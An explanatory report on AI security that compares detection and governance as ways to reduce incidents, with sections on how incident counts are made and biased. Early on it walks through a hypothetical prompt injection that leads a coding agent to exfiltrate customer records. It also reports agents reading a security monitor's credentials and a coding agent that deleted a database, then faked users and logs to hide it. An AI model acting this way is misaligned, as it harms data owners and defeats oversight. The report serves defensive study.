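# Detection and governance in AI security: what the evidence shows about reducing incidents

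## What counts as detection, governance and an AI security incident?

AI security is the work of preventing people from attacking or misusing AI systems, and preventing the systems from causing damage on their own. Organisations that run AI rely mainly on detection and governance. Detection means monitoring a system while it runs and flagging or blocking what looks harmful. Governance means deciding who may do what with the system, who checks, who can stop it and who is accountable for the result. Budgets and staff are limited, so organisations want to know how much each approach reduces the number of incidents. This is hard to establish, partly because researchers define these terms differently. Studies differ in which measures they count as governance and which as detection, and databases differ in which events they count as incidents.

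The subject has become more pressing as AI agents have spread. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model deciding each step. When an agent goes wrong, it may already have taken an action such as sending an email, whereas a chatbot only produces a bad answer.

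### An attack on a coding agent

Suppose a programmer at a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the billing software. The agent can read the company's code, query the customer database, search the web and send data over the network. While looking for documentation, it opens a web page where somebody has hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads the page to collect customer records and send them to an outside address. A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden ones. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

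The company's standing instructions may well tell the agent never to send out customer data. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction makes a leak less likely but can't enforce compliance, because the agent can misread or ignore it and an attacker can override it. Six other safeguards could still help.

An input filter checks the page when it arrives and can block it before the agent reads it. The filter is typically a classifier, a model that scores a piece of text or an action as harmful or harmless. It has to judge the page alone, without knowing what the agent will do next.

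An action monitor works later and checks what the agent does, including the order of events. In an example close to one from Kaptein and colleagues, a database read is innocuous, but a database read followed by an external email may be exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. A filter that checks each message separately can detect a social security number, but not that the agent had just read confidential records.

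A permission limit takes effect whether or not anybody notices the attack. If the company had set up the agent without access to customer records, the agent could still have followed the hidden paragraph's instructions, but it would have had no records to send. The company could also have left out web search. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests that a coding assistant may not need web search if it already has a curated copy of the software documentation, and warns that exposure to outside systems makes an agent more vulnerable to prompt injection. But some agents need a dangerous combination of permissions to do their jobs. If an agent must both read the database and send email, ordinary access control cannot distinguish proper use of those permissions from a leak.

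An approval rule requires a person to agree before data leaves the company. IMDA recommends these checkpoints for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending communications, permanently deleting data and making payments. It also asks for short, clear approval requests instead of long logs. The rule works only if the reviewer checks each request, and someone given a long block of text under time pressure may simply click "approve". Alarms also depend on people acting on them.

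A named owner decides in advance which data the agent may access and has the authority to switch it off during an incident, but does not stop any particular step. *Decision rights* establish who may pause, stop or restart a system, and *escalation* means passing an alarm to someone who holds those rights. In IMDA's sample allocation, senior leaders are responsible for data access limits and the escalation process, product teams for testing and monitoring, and security teams for the baseline guardrails.

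Finally, weeks later, an audit might find that the agent had a database permission nobody remembered granting, or that reviewers had been approving every request within two seconds. This would be too late to protect the stolen records, but it may prevent another theft if someone corrects the problem.

### Detection, governance and structural limits

Detection, then, means controls that inspect inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions while an AI system runs, and flag or block some of them. The input filter and the action monitor are detection. Governance means the rules, roles, approvals, audits, reporting duties and penalties that determine who may do what and who answers for it, which takes in the approval rule, the named owner and the audit. The permission limit is a *structural limit*: a technical restriction that holds whatever the system attempts. Cutting a system off from the network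 is another. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, write that structural mechanisms "enforce invariants regardless of model behavior", which is a fair statement of what separates them from a classifier that has to recognise an attack in order to stop it. (The restriction still has to cover the right thing, and somebody has to configure it correctly.)

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Suppose the action monitor checks 10,010 actions, 10 of them harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful ones along with 100 harmless ones. Its *recall*, the share of harmful events it flags, is 80%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless events it flags, is 1%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged events that are harmful, is 8 out of 108, or about 7%. A vendor who quotes only recall and the false positive rate leaves out that staff will spend most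 of their time on false alarms.

Structural limits don't fit neatly into either of the other two categories because they involve both governance and engineering. Somebody with authority decides that the coding agent should not see customer data, and an engineer configures the database so that it cannot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes both parts in a single line of its cybersecurity framework, which calls for access permissions that are "defined in a policy, managed, enforced, and reviewed".

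Published work accordingly puts access controls in different places:

- NIST (2024) divides security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Access control falls under Protect, outside both Govern and Detect. A preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, applies the framework to AI.
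- Kaptein and colleagues list access control among existing "governance mechanisms", next to prompts, content filters and human approval. On their usage an input filter is governance too, although they deny the name to checks that run inside the agent's own code and call those self-regulation.
- IMDA places permission limits, approvals, assigned responsibilities and continuous monitoring in one governance framework.
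- Ng and colleagues take nearly the same set of safeguards and put them on the runtime side. They sort them into preventive, detective, corrective and structural mechanisms. Permission gates are preventive, sandboxes (sealed environments in which an agent can run code without touching anything else) are structural, and referral to a human is corrective.
- IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) discusses missing access controls and missing governance policies together as "the AI oversight gap". For the 2026 edition, ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) lists six comparable governance controls (approval processes, governance technology, governance frameworks, staff training, audits for unapproved AI and adversarial testing) and reports access controls as a separate item.

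"Access control" can mean limiting what an AI agent can reach, as in the coding example, or limiting who can reach the AI. A company could be strict about one and careless about the other. IBM's 2026 figures, as ComplexDiscovery explains them, use the second meaning: role-based access and multifactor authentication on the AI models.

The choice among these classifications can change the apparent result of a comparison, although none of them is wrong. If blocking an agent's access to the customer database prevents a leak, that counts as evidence for governance under IMDA's classification and for runtime controls under that of Ng and colleagues. The rest of this report therefore uses each study's own classification and notes where a study's "governance" includes access controls.

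### Incidents, near misses and where they come from

An *incident* here is an event in which an AI system causes or suffers actual harm or unauthorised access. If the customer records reach the outside address, the company has had an incident. A *near miss* is an event that is stopped before it causes harm, for example because the monitor blocks the transfer.

This definition follows the narrower of two conventions. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They class events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, uses a broader definition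 that includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Laws differ in the same way. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" requires actual harm, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before anyone is hurt.

So the blocked transfer would count in one collection and not in the other. A company with a good monitor could look worse under the broad definition, since every attack it catches adds to its total. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of where one incident ends and the next begins. If the same hidden paragraph works on forty agents at forty companies, that could count as one incident or forty.

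Incidents also differ in who, if anyone, intended them. In the coding example, an outsider attacks an AI system by turning the company's agent against the company. Ng and colleagues cite a real attack of this kind, EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft's M365 Copilot. They describe it as the first "zero-click" data breach in a production language-model system, meaning that the victim did not have to do anything.

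Misuse by users is different, because the AI may work as designed. The user may mean harm, as when a criminal has a model write malware, or may be careless. In 2023, for example, Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT, and a company-wide ban followed. The OECD definition covers both, since Perset and Aranda include intentional and unintentional misuse under "use".

Sometimes there is no attacker. Ng and colleagues recount how a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. IMDA notes that an agent may also disclose sensitive data because it fails to recognise the data as sensitive.

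A safeguard that works against one of these may do nothing against another. A filter for planted instructions can't catch an agent's own mistake, while a block on deleting databases works in either case. Neither would have helped Samsung, where employees moved the data themselves. It therefore matters which incidents a survey's labels cover. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) uses "AI-related breach" to mean an attack on an organisation's AI models or applications, and "AI-driven attack" to mean one in which the attackers use AI tools, whether or not the target is an AI system.

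### Frequency, duration and cost

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines *exposure* as "the opportunity for harm to occur". In practice, exposure can be measured in sessions, hours that agents ran, or organisation-years (ten organisations observed for two years make twenty). The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure.

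If the company has two leaks in 10,000 agent sessions one year and four in 80,000 the next, the number of leaks has doubled but the rate has fallen from 2 to 0.5 per 10,000 sessions. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and say it suggests existing safeguards are working.

A fall in incidents after a company adds a safeguard does suggest that the safeguard worked, but the fall might have other causes. The company may have bought a better model that year, or attackers may have moved on to easier targets. To credit the safeguard, researchers need to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same systems over the same period without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so they approximate it by comparing similar systems with and without the safeguard, or by *replay*, which means running the safeguard on the records of a past incident to see whether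 it would have flagged the incident.

A safeguard can reduce the frequency, duration or cost of incidents. Removing the agent's database permission lowers frequency by preventing the leak. An alarm that lets staff cut the connection after 200 of 50,000 records have leaked shortens the leak without preventing it. Encrypting the records so a thief cannot read them may lower the cost even if frequency and duration stay the same. All three improvements are worth having, but a study of one does not measure the others.

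NIST makes a similar distinction between its functions. Govern, Identify and Protect help prevent and prepare for incidents, while Govern, Detect, Respond and Recover help discover and manage them. Governance is in both groups, but detection is only in the second. That fits conventional security monitoring, where an alarm often means that an intruder is already inside. But an AI monitor that blocks the agent's transfer before any data leaves is preventing an incident, even though this is also called monitoring.

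Much of the survey evidence is about how long breaches last and how much they cost. The 2026 edition of IBM's breach study covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. On average, they took 247 days to identify and contain the breach, which cost them $4.99 million. According to ComplexDiscovery, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, while shorter ones averaged $4.32 million. IBM puts the average cost for prompt injection, the attack in the coding example, at $5.89 million.

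Figures like these come only from organisations that had a breach, so they can show which practices go together with shorter or cheaper breaches, but not which go together with fewer breaches. This is a case of *selection bias*, error that arises because the organisations or events in a study differ from those left out. For example, IBM reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. This may be strong evidence that access controls prevent breaches, but to find out one would need the corresponding percentage among similar organisations that had no breach, and the study includes no such organisations.

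## Why might each approach reduce incidents?

IBM's survey doesn't show what prevents breaches, so it helps to consider how detection and governance might each reduce incidents, and what researchers should observe if each explanation is right. Most writers on the subject want some of both and disagree mainly about which one organisations lack.

### The case for detection

The simplest argument for automated monitoring is speed. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a CrowdStrike report of attackers using AI to spread from one machine to others in 27 seconds, and a Mandiant report of 22-second handoffs between attackers. A person will not read an alert, assess it, pass it on and revoke access in that time, but a program that checks each action before it runs can respond fast enough. Both figures come from intrusions into company networks, not from AI agents that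 went wrong, but agents also act faster than people can read. Speed is a much weaker argument for monitors that only alert staff, so monitors that block actions should prevent more incidents than alert-only monitors with the same recall. The gap should be widest for incidents that are over in seconds.

A detector also does not depend on the model behaving well. Ng and colleagues build much of their case on this, arguing that training gives a model statistical tendencies that may fail without anyone noticing. A rule that a person must approve every command to the operating system fails visibly, so engineers can fix it within hours. They also distrust what agents report about their own work, and want the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, to require proof. In the coding example, the harness would accept the billing fix only after rerunning the company's tests. Kaptein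 and colleagues add that checks should run outside the agent, because an agent that can write code could write code that bypasses its own checks. Researchers can test all this by monitoring a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitor's recall falls.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list and forbid every harmful combination in advance. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, delegates a task to the trading agent, and receives an answer containing related information. Neither agent has broken a rule, but a monitor that covers both could catch the combination. Somebody still has to write the rule the monitor applies, unless the monitor is a model that can assess new sequences. To test that ability fairly, researchers would withhold whole types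 of attack while building the monitor and then measure its recall on them.

Ng and colleagues argue that training alone cannot make agents safe and that safety should be enforced at runtime. The "runtime contract" they propose includes governance measures, such as human approval and tamper-evident logs for auditors. They also coded 52 past incidents and judged that a working harness would have fully prevented most of them.

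### What detectors miss, and what alarms cost

The main objection to detection is that detectors recognise familiar patterns but miss new ones. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes input filters as prone to false positives and false negatives, and fixed rules as strict but inflexible.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give one reason such errors are hard to avoid. They looked for unapproved AI agents on company computers, and argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. Ordinary software installers also hold a connection open and run commands. In a small test with 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis's tool, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and detected every agent in most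 runs, but it detected an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three.

Defenders of detection usually reply that an organisation should use several layers. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both rely on the same language model, they may miss the same attacks, and then close to 10% still get through. Ng and colleagues describe their layers as independent, and much of the benefit they can expect depends on that. Adding a layer also does not always help. In *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, two of three open-source runtime defences raised most models' overall scores by roughly 2 to 8 points. The third made little difference overall and lowered one model's score from 47.6 to 44.0.

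Attackers can also target the monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's tests in 2026. It says the agents also read sensor credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls and warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

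Even a good detector can flood staff with false alarms. In the coding example, more than nine in ten alarms were false. Automatic blocking means staff don't have to read the alarms, but each false one stops somebody's legitimate work, which gives people a reason to switch the monitor off.

### The case for governance

Governance can prevent incidents before an agent runs, because a company can decide not to deploy it at all, or to deploy it without access to the customer database. Either decision works even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Kaptein and colleagues criticize access control in other respects, but they call it genuine enforcement because it rules out every sequence of steps that includes the forbidden action. If a company withdraws a permission, incidents that require it should therefore fall to nearly zero, while unrelated kinds should continue at the same rate. Kaptein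 and colleagues also warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated, so a study testing this prediction would have to count incidents that arise that way too.

Another argument is that finding a problem does not settle who has to deal with it. GitLab's *AI can detect vulnerabilities, but who governs risk?* (2026) responds to the launch of Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that finds flaws in code and proposes fixes. GitLab argues that people still have to define acceptable risk and decide whether the software is safe to ship. According to InfoQ's *GitLab Suggests AI Can Detect Vulnerabilities But it's AI Governance That Determines Risk*, the company recommends blocking a release when a flaw is severe enough and recording an approval whenever somebody accepts a risk. InfoQ finds similar positions at NIST, Microsoft and IBM.

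GitLab sells a platform that does these things, and its post is about flaws in code, not the behaviour of agents. But Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, who favour automation, make a similar complaint. They write that security, legal, compliance, personnel and business departments each handle part of AI governance, but none of them owns enforcement. They cite a report by the assessment firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations give authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer, who often cannot halt a deployment. If ownership matters, shutdown should follow an alarm sooner where a named person has the power to stop the system.

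Staff also have to act on alarms. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Clear rules about which alarms require a pause would leave less of that decision to on-call staff. A larger share of true alarms should then lead to a stop, even if the detector stays the same.

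Incentives affect whether a company runs a monitor at all. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had told executives they were worried about inadequate monitoring of models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Marcus is a severe critic of OpenAI, and the account comes from the employees, but if it is accurate, a better classifier would not have changed the executives' decision. Fines, liability or a regulator with the power to delay a release might have. If so, incidents should fall where such rules take effect, relative to similar companies elsewhere.

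Rules can also create bad incentives. US nuclear plants are not allowed to change their security plans in ways that reduce effectiveness, so a plant that makes a voluntary improvement has to keep it. *Advancing Nuclear Security* (Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators often hesitate to make improvements for this reason. An AI rule that punished companies for ever removing a monitor could discourage them from trying new ones.

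### Paper policies and slow decisions

Critics of governance object most to policies that are written but not enforced. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that existing frameworks, including NIST's framework for AI risk and the EU AI Act, define what organisations should do but provide no mechanism to enforce it at runtime. They describe an "attestation deficit", in which organisations have policies but cannot prove they enforced them. In a survey they cite, half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day.

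Employees may ignore the policy. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. They also cite a modelling study of employees who bring their own AI tools to work, in which bans left risk close to its baseline.

The reply is to automate the policy. In a later product post, GitLab (2026) distinguishes "a policy that exists" from "a policy that runs", and describes mandatory security scans that its platform adds to every software release. Automation seems to answer the complaint well, but it makes governance depend on runtime controls. Canale and Soulis argue that governance also depends on detection, because a company cannot deliberately retire an unapproved agent it has not found. They call detection necessary for governance but not sufficient.

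Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also call it an "architectural impossibility" for a human process to intervene within 27 seconds. This is a strong objection to approvals and escalations that begin after an attack has started, but it doesn't apply to decisions made earlier. For example, removing a database permission in March still protects the database during a 27-second attack in September.

The volume of requests is a harder problem for human approval. Kaptein and colleagues note that a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of individually harmless actions. They would keep human approval but use a policy to determine when to ask for it and what the reviewer sees. This should reduce the number of requests, provided the policy selects the right ones for review.

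### Designs that combine the two

Several papers from 2026 propose systems that turn an organisation's policies into runtime checks. None of them tests a complete system.

- Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose five layers of software that would find AI tools, score their risk, permit or block actions within a tenth of a second, keep records and suggest changes to policy. They have not built a prototype. Instead they compare the design with three past incidents, and estimate that it would have stopped one of them in under a second. In that incident, an AI agent at Meta posted unsolicited advice that led to engineers gaining access to restricted systems.
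- Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should never hold more authority than everyone in the chain that delegated the task to it. A hijacked agent could then do only limited damage, even if no filter recognised the attack. Tallam built and tested the core that makes policy decisions, which took a few millionths of a second each, but left a test of the full system with live agents for later.
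- Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that take into account everything an agent has done so far. They present no implementation or experiments.

Some of these authors have commercial ties. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with the firm Kyvvu, and Tallam lists an address at the AI company Kamiwaza.

### A simple model

A small formula helps to show why detection and governance depend on each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real organisation:

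expected incidents = N × h × (1 − d × a)

N is exposure, such as the number of agent sessions in a year. h is the chance that a session produces a harmful event, d is the chance that a monitor detects the event in time to stop it, and a is the chance that the alarm then leads to a stop. The share of harmful events that the organisation stops is d × a.

Suppose a company has N = 10,000 sessions and a fraction h = 1/1,000 of them produce a harmful event. Without a monitor, it should expect N × h = 10 incidents.

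| Situation | d | a | Incidents remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector, half of alarms lead to a stop | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Same response, better detector | 0.99 | 0.5 | 5.05 |
| Same detector, better response | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Weak detector, good response | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Weak detector, perfect response | 0.3 | 1 | 7.0 |

In the first situation, a detector that misses a tenth as many events would prevent less than half an incident more a year, because staff fail to stop the system after half of the alarms. Getting staff to act on 90% of alarms would prevent 3.6 more. With the weak detector, a perfect response would prevent only 0.3 more, while raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 would reduce the total from 7.3 incidents to 1.9.

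An extra percentage point of d prevents N × h × a / 100 incidents, and an extra percentage point of a prevents N × h × d / 100. Raising the lower of the two by a point therefore prevents more incidents than raising the higher, so whether to improve detection or governance first could differ between organizations.

Automatic blocking brings a close to 1, since nobody has to respond. With d at 0.9, about one incident would remain. Governance can also lower N, by restricting where the company uses agents, or h, by removing dangerous permissions. Halving either one halves the incidents that remain, whatever d and a are. But when the company lowers N, it also loses the work those agents would have done.

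Security engineers at nuclear sites have used a similar calculation for years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text, defines the effectiveness of a site's defences as the probability that guards interrupt an intruder multiplied by the probability that they then neutralise the intruder, so both are necessary. Pickrell and colleagues still propose this kind of measure for US plants, and report a pilot study at the Monticello nuclear plant in 2025 that used simulated attacks.

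The Sandia text counts only timely detection. If guards need five minutes to arrive, an alarm is useful when the thief is eight minutes from finishing but too late when two minutes are left. Likewise, if an AI agent can leak the records in 27 seconds and a person needs five minutes to cut the connection, d is zero for that leak, however accurate the classifier is. Recall in a laboratory test is therefore not the same as d.

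Sandia also rates a whole site by its most vulnerable path. An AI monitor might catch 95% of leaks by email and 20% through web requests. An attacker who knows this will use web requests, so averaging the two rates would overstate the protection. The average is more reasonable for an agent's own mistakes, because nobody is deliberately looking for the less protected channel.

Finally, raising d can lower a. Suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, which raises d from 0.9 to 0.99, but the extra false alarms wear staff down and a falls from 0.5 to 0.45. With the more sensitive monitor, the expected number of incidents rises slightly, from 5.5 to about 5.55.

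## Why is it hard to count incidents that did not happen?

Suppose the company with the coding agent installs an action monitor in January. It had four leaks the year before and has two this year. The monitor may have prevented two leaks, ten if attackers tried much harder this year, or none.

The number of incidents a safeguard prevented in a year is the number the company would have had that year without it, minus the number it had with it. The company can try to count the incidents that happened, but it never observes the counterfactual number and has to estimate it from other companies or earlier years.

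Some substitutes for Y₀ are weak. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) studied more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. Other researchers had gathered the prompts from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. The number of prompts fell after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023 and made it harder to jailbreak. Cebrian and colleagues extended the earlier upward trend past June and compared it with the actual number of prompts.

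The update may well have caused the fall, but the projection assumes that the growth of early 2023, just after ChatGPT became famous, would have continued. Fads often end by themselves. The collection also contains only prompts that people shared publicly, so a move to private channels would look like a fall in jailbreaking.

### What an incident count is made of

Even Y₁ is harder to count than it sounds. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count depends not only on exposure and the incident rate but also on the chance that somebody notices and reports an incident. Roughly:

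recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents recorded

A safeguard should lower the incident rate. If the recorded number changes, though, any of the three could be responsible.

One case study concerns self-driving cars, whose operators must report certain crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency recorded nearly twice as many relevant crashes in 2025 as in 2024, up from 537 to 1,021. But the miles driven more than tripled, from roughly 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4.

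The crash figures are fairly reliable because reporting is compulsory, although several companies may report the same crash. The mileage is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues found no published total for 2025, so they started from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up using Waymo's share of the industry. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using only one of those figures would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or about 7.5 crashes per million miles, both below 9.4. The calculation doesn't explain why the rate fell, since either better software or easier roads would lower it.

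The best-known count of AI incidents is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. It gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors keep adding incidents to past years, so both figures may change.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, includes an index of AI usage that can serve as a measure of exposure. The index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, message volumes, the amount of text that models process and business spending on AI. It grew by about 350% a year from 2023 to 2025, so usage each year was about 4.5 times that of the year before. By this measure, recorded incidents per unit of usage would have fallen to about 34% of the 2024 level (1.55 / 4.5).

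AI use may therefore have become about three times safer. Or it may be no safer, and journalists may have covered a third as large a share of incidents because a chatbot's mistake is no longer news. We can't tell which from the two counts.

Trout and colleagues did a similar calculation with their own incident index, which includes lawsuits and company disclosures. They found that incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over two years. This ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources. The decline is therefore unlikely to come from a single source, but this check can't reveal an error that most of the sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing. They have only three yearly data points and treat the result as an indication of direction.

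Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations, and 8% reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

It is hard to tell whether cyberattacks are succeeding more often because nobody records how many are attempted. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies were succeeding more often. In data from Verizon, a US telecoms company, breaches at financial organisations known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mostly to noise, partly because a different mix of organisations contributes data to Verizon each year. To calculate a success rate, they would also have needed the number of attempted attacks, including failures that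 nobody noticed. They concluded that the public evidence was not enough to answer the question.

### How incidents get into a database

Public databases probably capture only a small share of AI incidents, and that share varies a lot between kinds of incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles an incident must clear to be included. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 80% of the incidents reaching each hurdle cleared it, only 26% would end up in the database. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user is much more likely to clear all six than a scoring system that quietly treats people in some postcodes unfairly, in a country where few journalists write in English.

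The two main databases collect incidents differently. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically in several languages. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. According to Stanford HAI, the OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025.

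Some of the gap comes from double counting. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an article published a week later can create a second entry for the same event. A single entry can also cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two entries for 2024, covering two cases. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated that they covered 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few described whole populations of users.

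Databases built on media coverage also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies told their investors. A ranking of companies by number of incidents therefore partly reflects how much the press writes about them.

A specialised catalogue has its own biases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. Actual harm occurred in 184 of them (38%). But 285 of the records are research demonstrations or vulnerabilities reported to the vendor, and only five of those involved harm. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how many demonstrations researchers publish.

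Data like these could easily lead to a false conclusion about governance. Among generative AI agents that took some action themselves, harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents, but in only 8% of those about agents that needed a person's approval for important actions. This difference is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because the approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are demonstrations or vulnerability reports. Harm occurred in the other two. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for how each event became public, the shares were 41% with approval and 45% for full autonomy. They don't treat the adjusted figures as reliable either, because the figures depend on so few records.

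Public records also contain little about safeguards that worked. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and for 390 of their 487 records the sources don't reveal how any safeguard performed. They conclude that nobody should use the catalogue to estimate how effective safeguards are. (Their employer sells agent-security products, so this is not a conclusion that favours it.)

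*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive records on their own systems, while public databases depend on news and voluntary submissions. But companies have little reason to publish embarrassing records. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires authorities to publish the incident reports they receive.

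Statistical corrections can help with some of this, but they cannot recover incidents that never leave a trace. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in public attention from a rise in risk.

### When better monitoring makes a company look worse

A monitor can change both the number of incidents and the share that people notice. Suppose a company has 10 incidents in a year and notices 30% of them. It then buys a better monitor, which blocks some attacks and reveals most of the rest.

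| | Actual incidents | Share noticed | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new monitor | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| After the new monitor | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

The company has 40% fewer incidents, but its recorded total has risen by 60%. The total would have fallen only if the company still noticed fewer than half of its incidents. A competitor that has 10 incidents and keeps its old monitor still records 3, so it looks safer.

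OpenAI's published figures are hard to interpret because companies that invest more in detection "surface more violations", as Trout and colleagues put it. They calculate that an index of OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Users may have misbehaved nearly as often per message as before, or they may have misbehaved much less while OpenAI got better at catching them.

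People also notice incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Training staff to recognise incidents could therefore increase the number of reported incidents even if the systems did not change.

How an authority handles reports can affect which reports it receives later. Cebrian and colleagues simulated supervisors who receive more reports than they can investigate. Supervisors who took the highest-priority reports first dealt well with serious risks identified by experts, but could neglect problems reported by ordinary users, who might then report less. Cebrian and colleagues assumed this drop in reporting rather than demonstrating it, but it is plausible that people stop reporting when nothing happens.

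Changes in what people notice distort detection studies more than governance studies, because the detector being studied is often also used to count incidents. Governance studies have the same problem when the rule being studied requires incident reporting.

### Why comparisons between companies can mislead

A company that audits its AI agents and gives somebody the authority to stop them is probably careful in other ways too. It may hire better engineers, fix flaws faster and avoid the riskiest uses of AI. If it has fewer incidents, a researcher who simply compares it with other companies will attribute the effect of all of these to governance. This self-selection is mainly a problem for governance studies, because a company usually adopts governance across the whole organization, whereas it can run a detector on half of its sessions and compare the two halves.

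Companies also tighten their security after a breach, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. If a survey in December asks whether a company was breached this year and which controls it has now, the companies with controls may well have had more breaches. Asking when the company adopted each control would help. Comparing the same company before and after it adopted a control does not fully solve the problem, because a company that acts after an unusually bad year will probably have a better next year whatever it does (regression to the mean). Companies may also buy detection software after a breach, but this bias is more serious for governance, where researchers more often have to rely on surveys at a single point in time.

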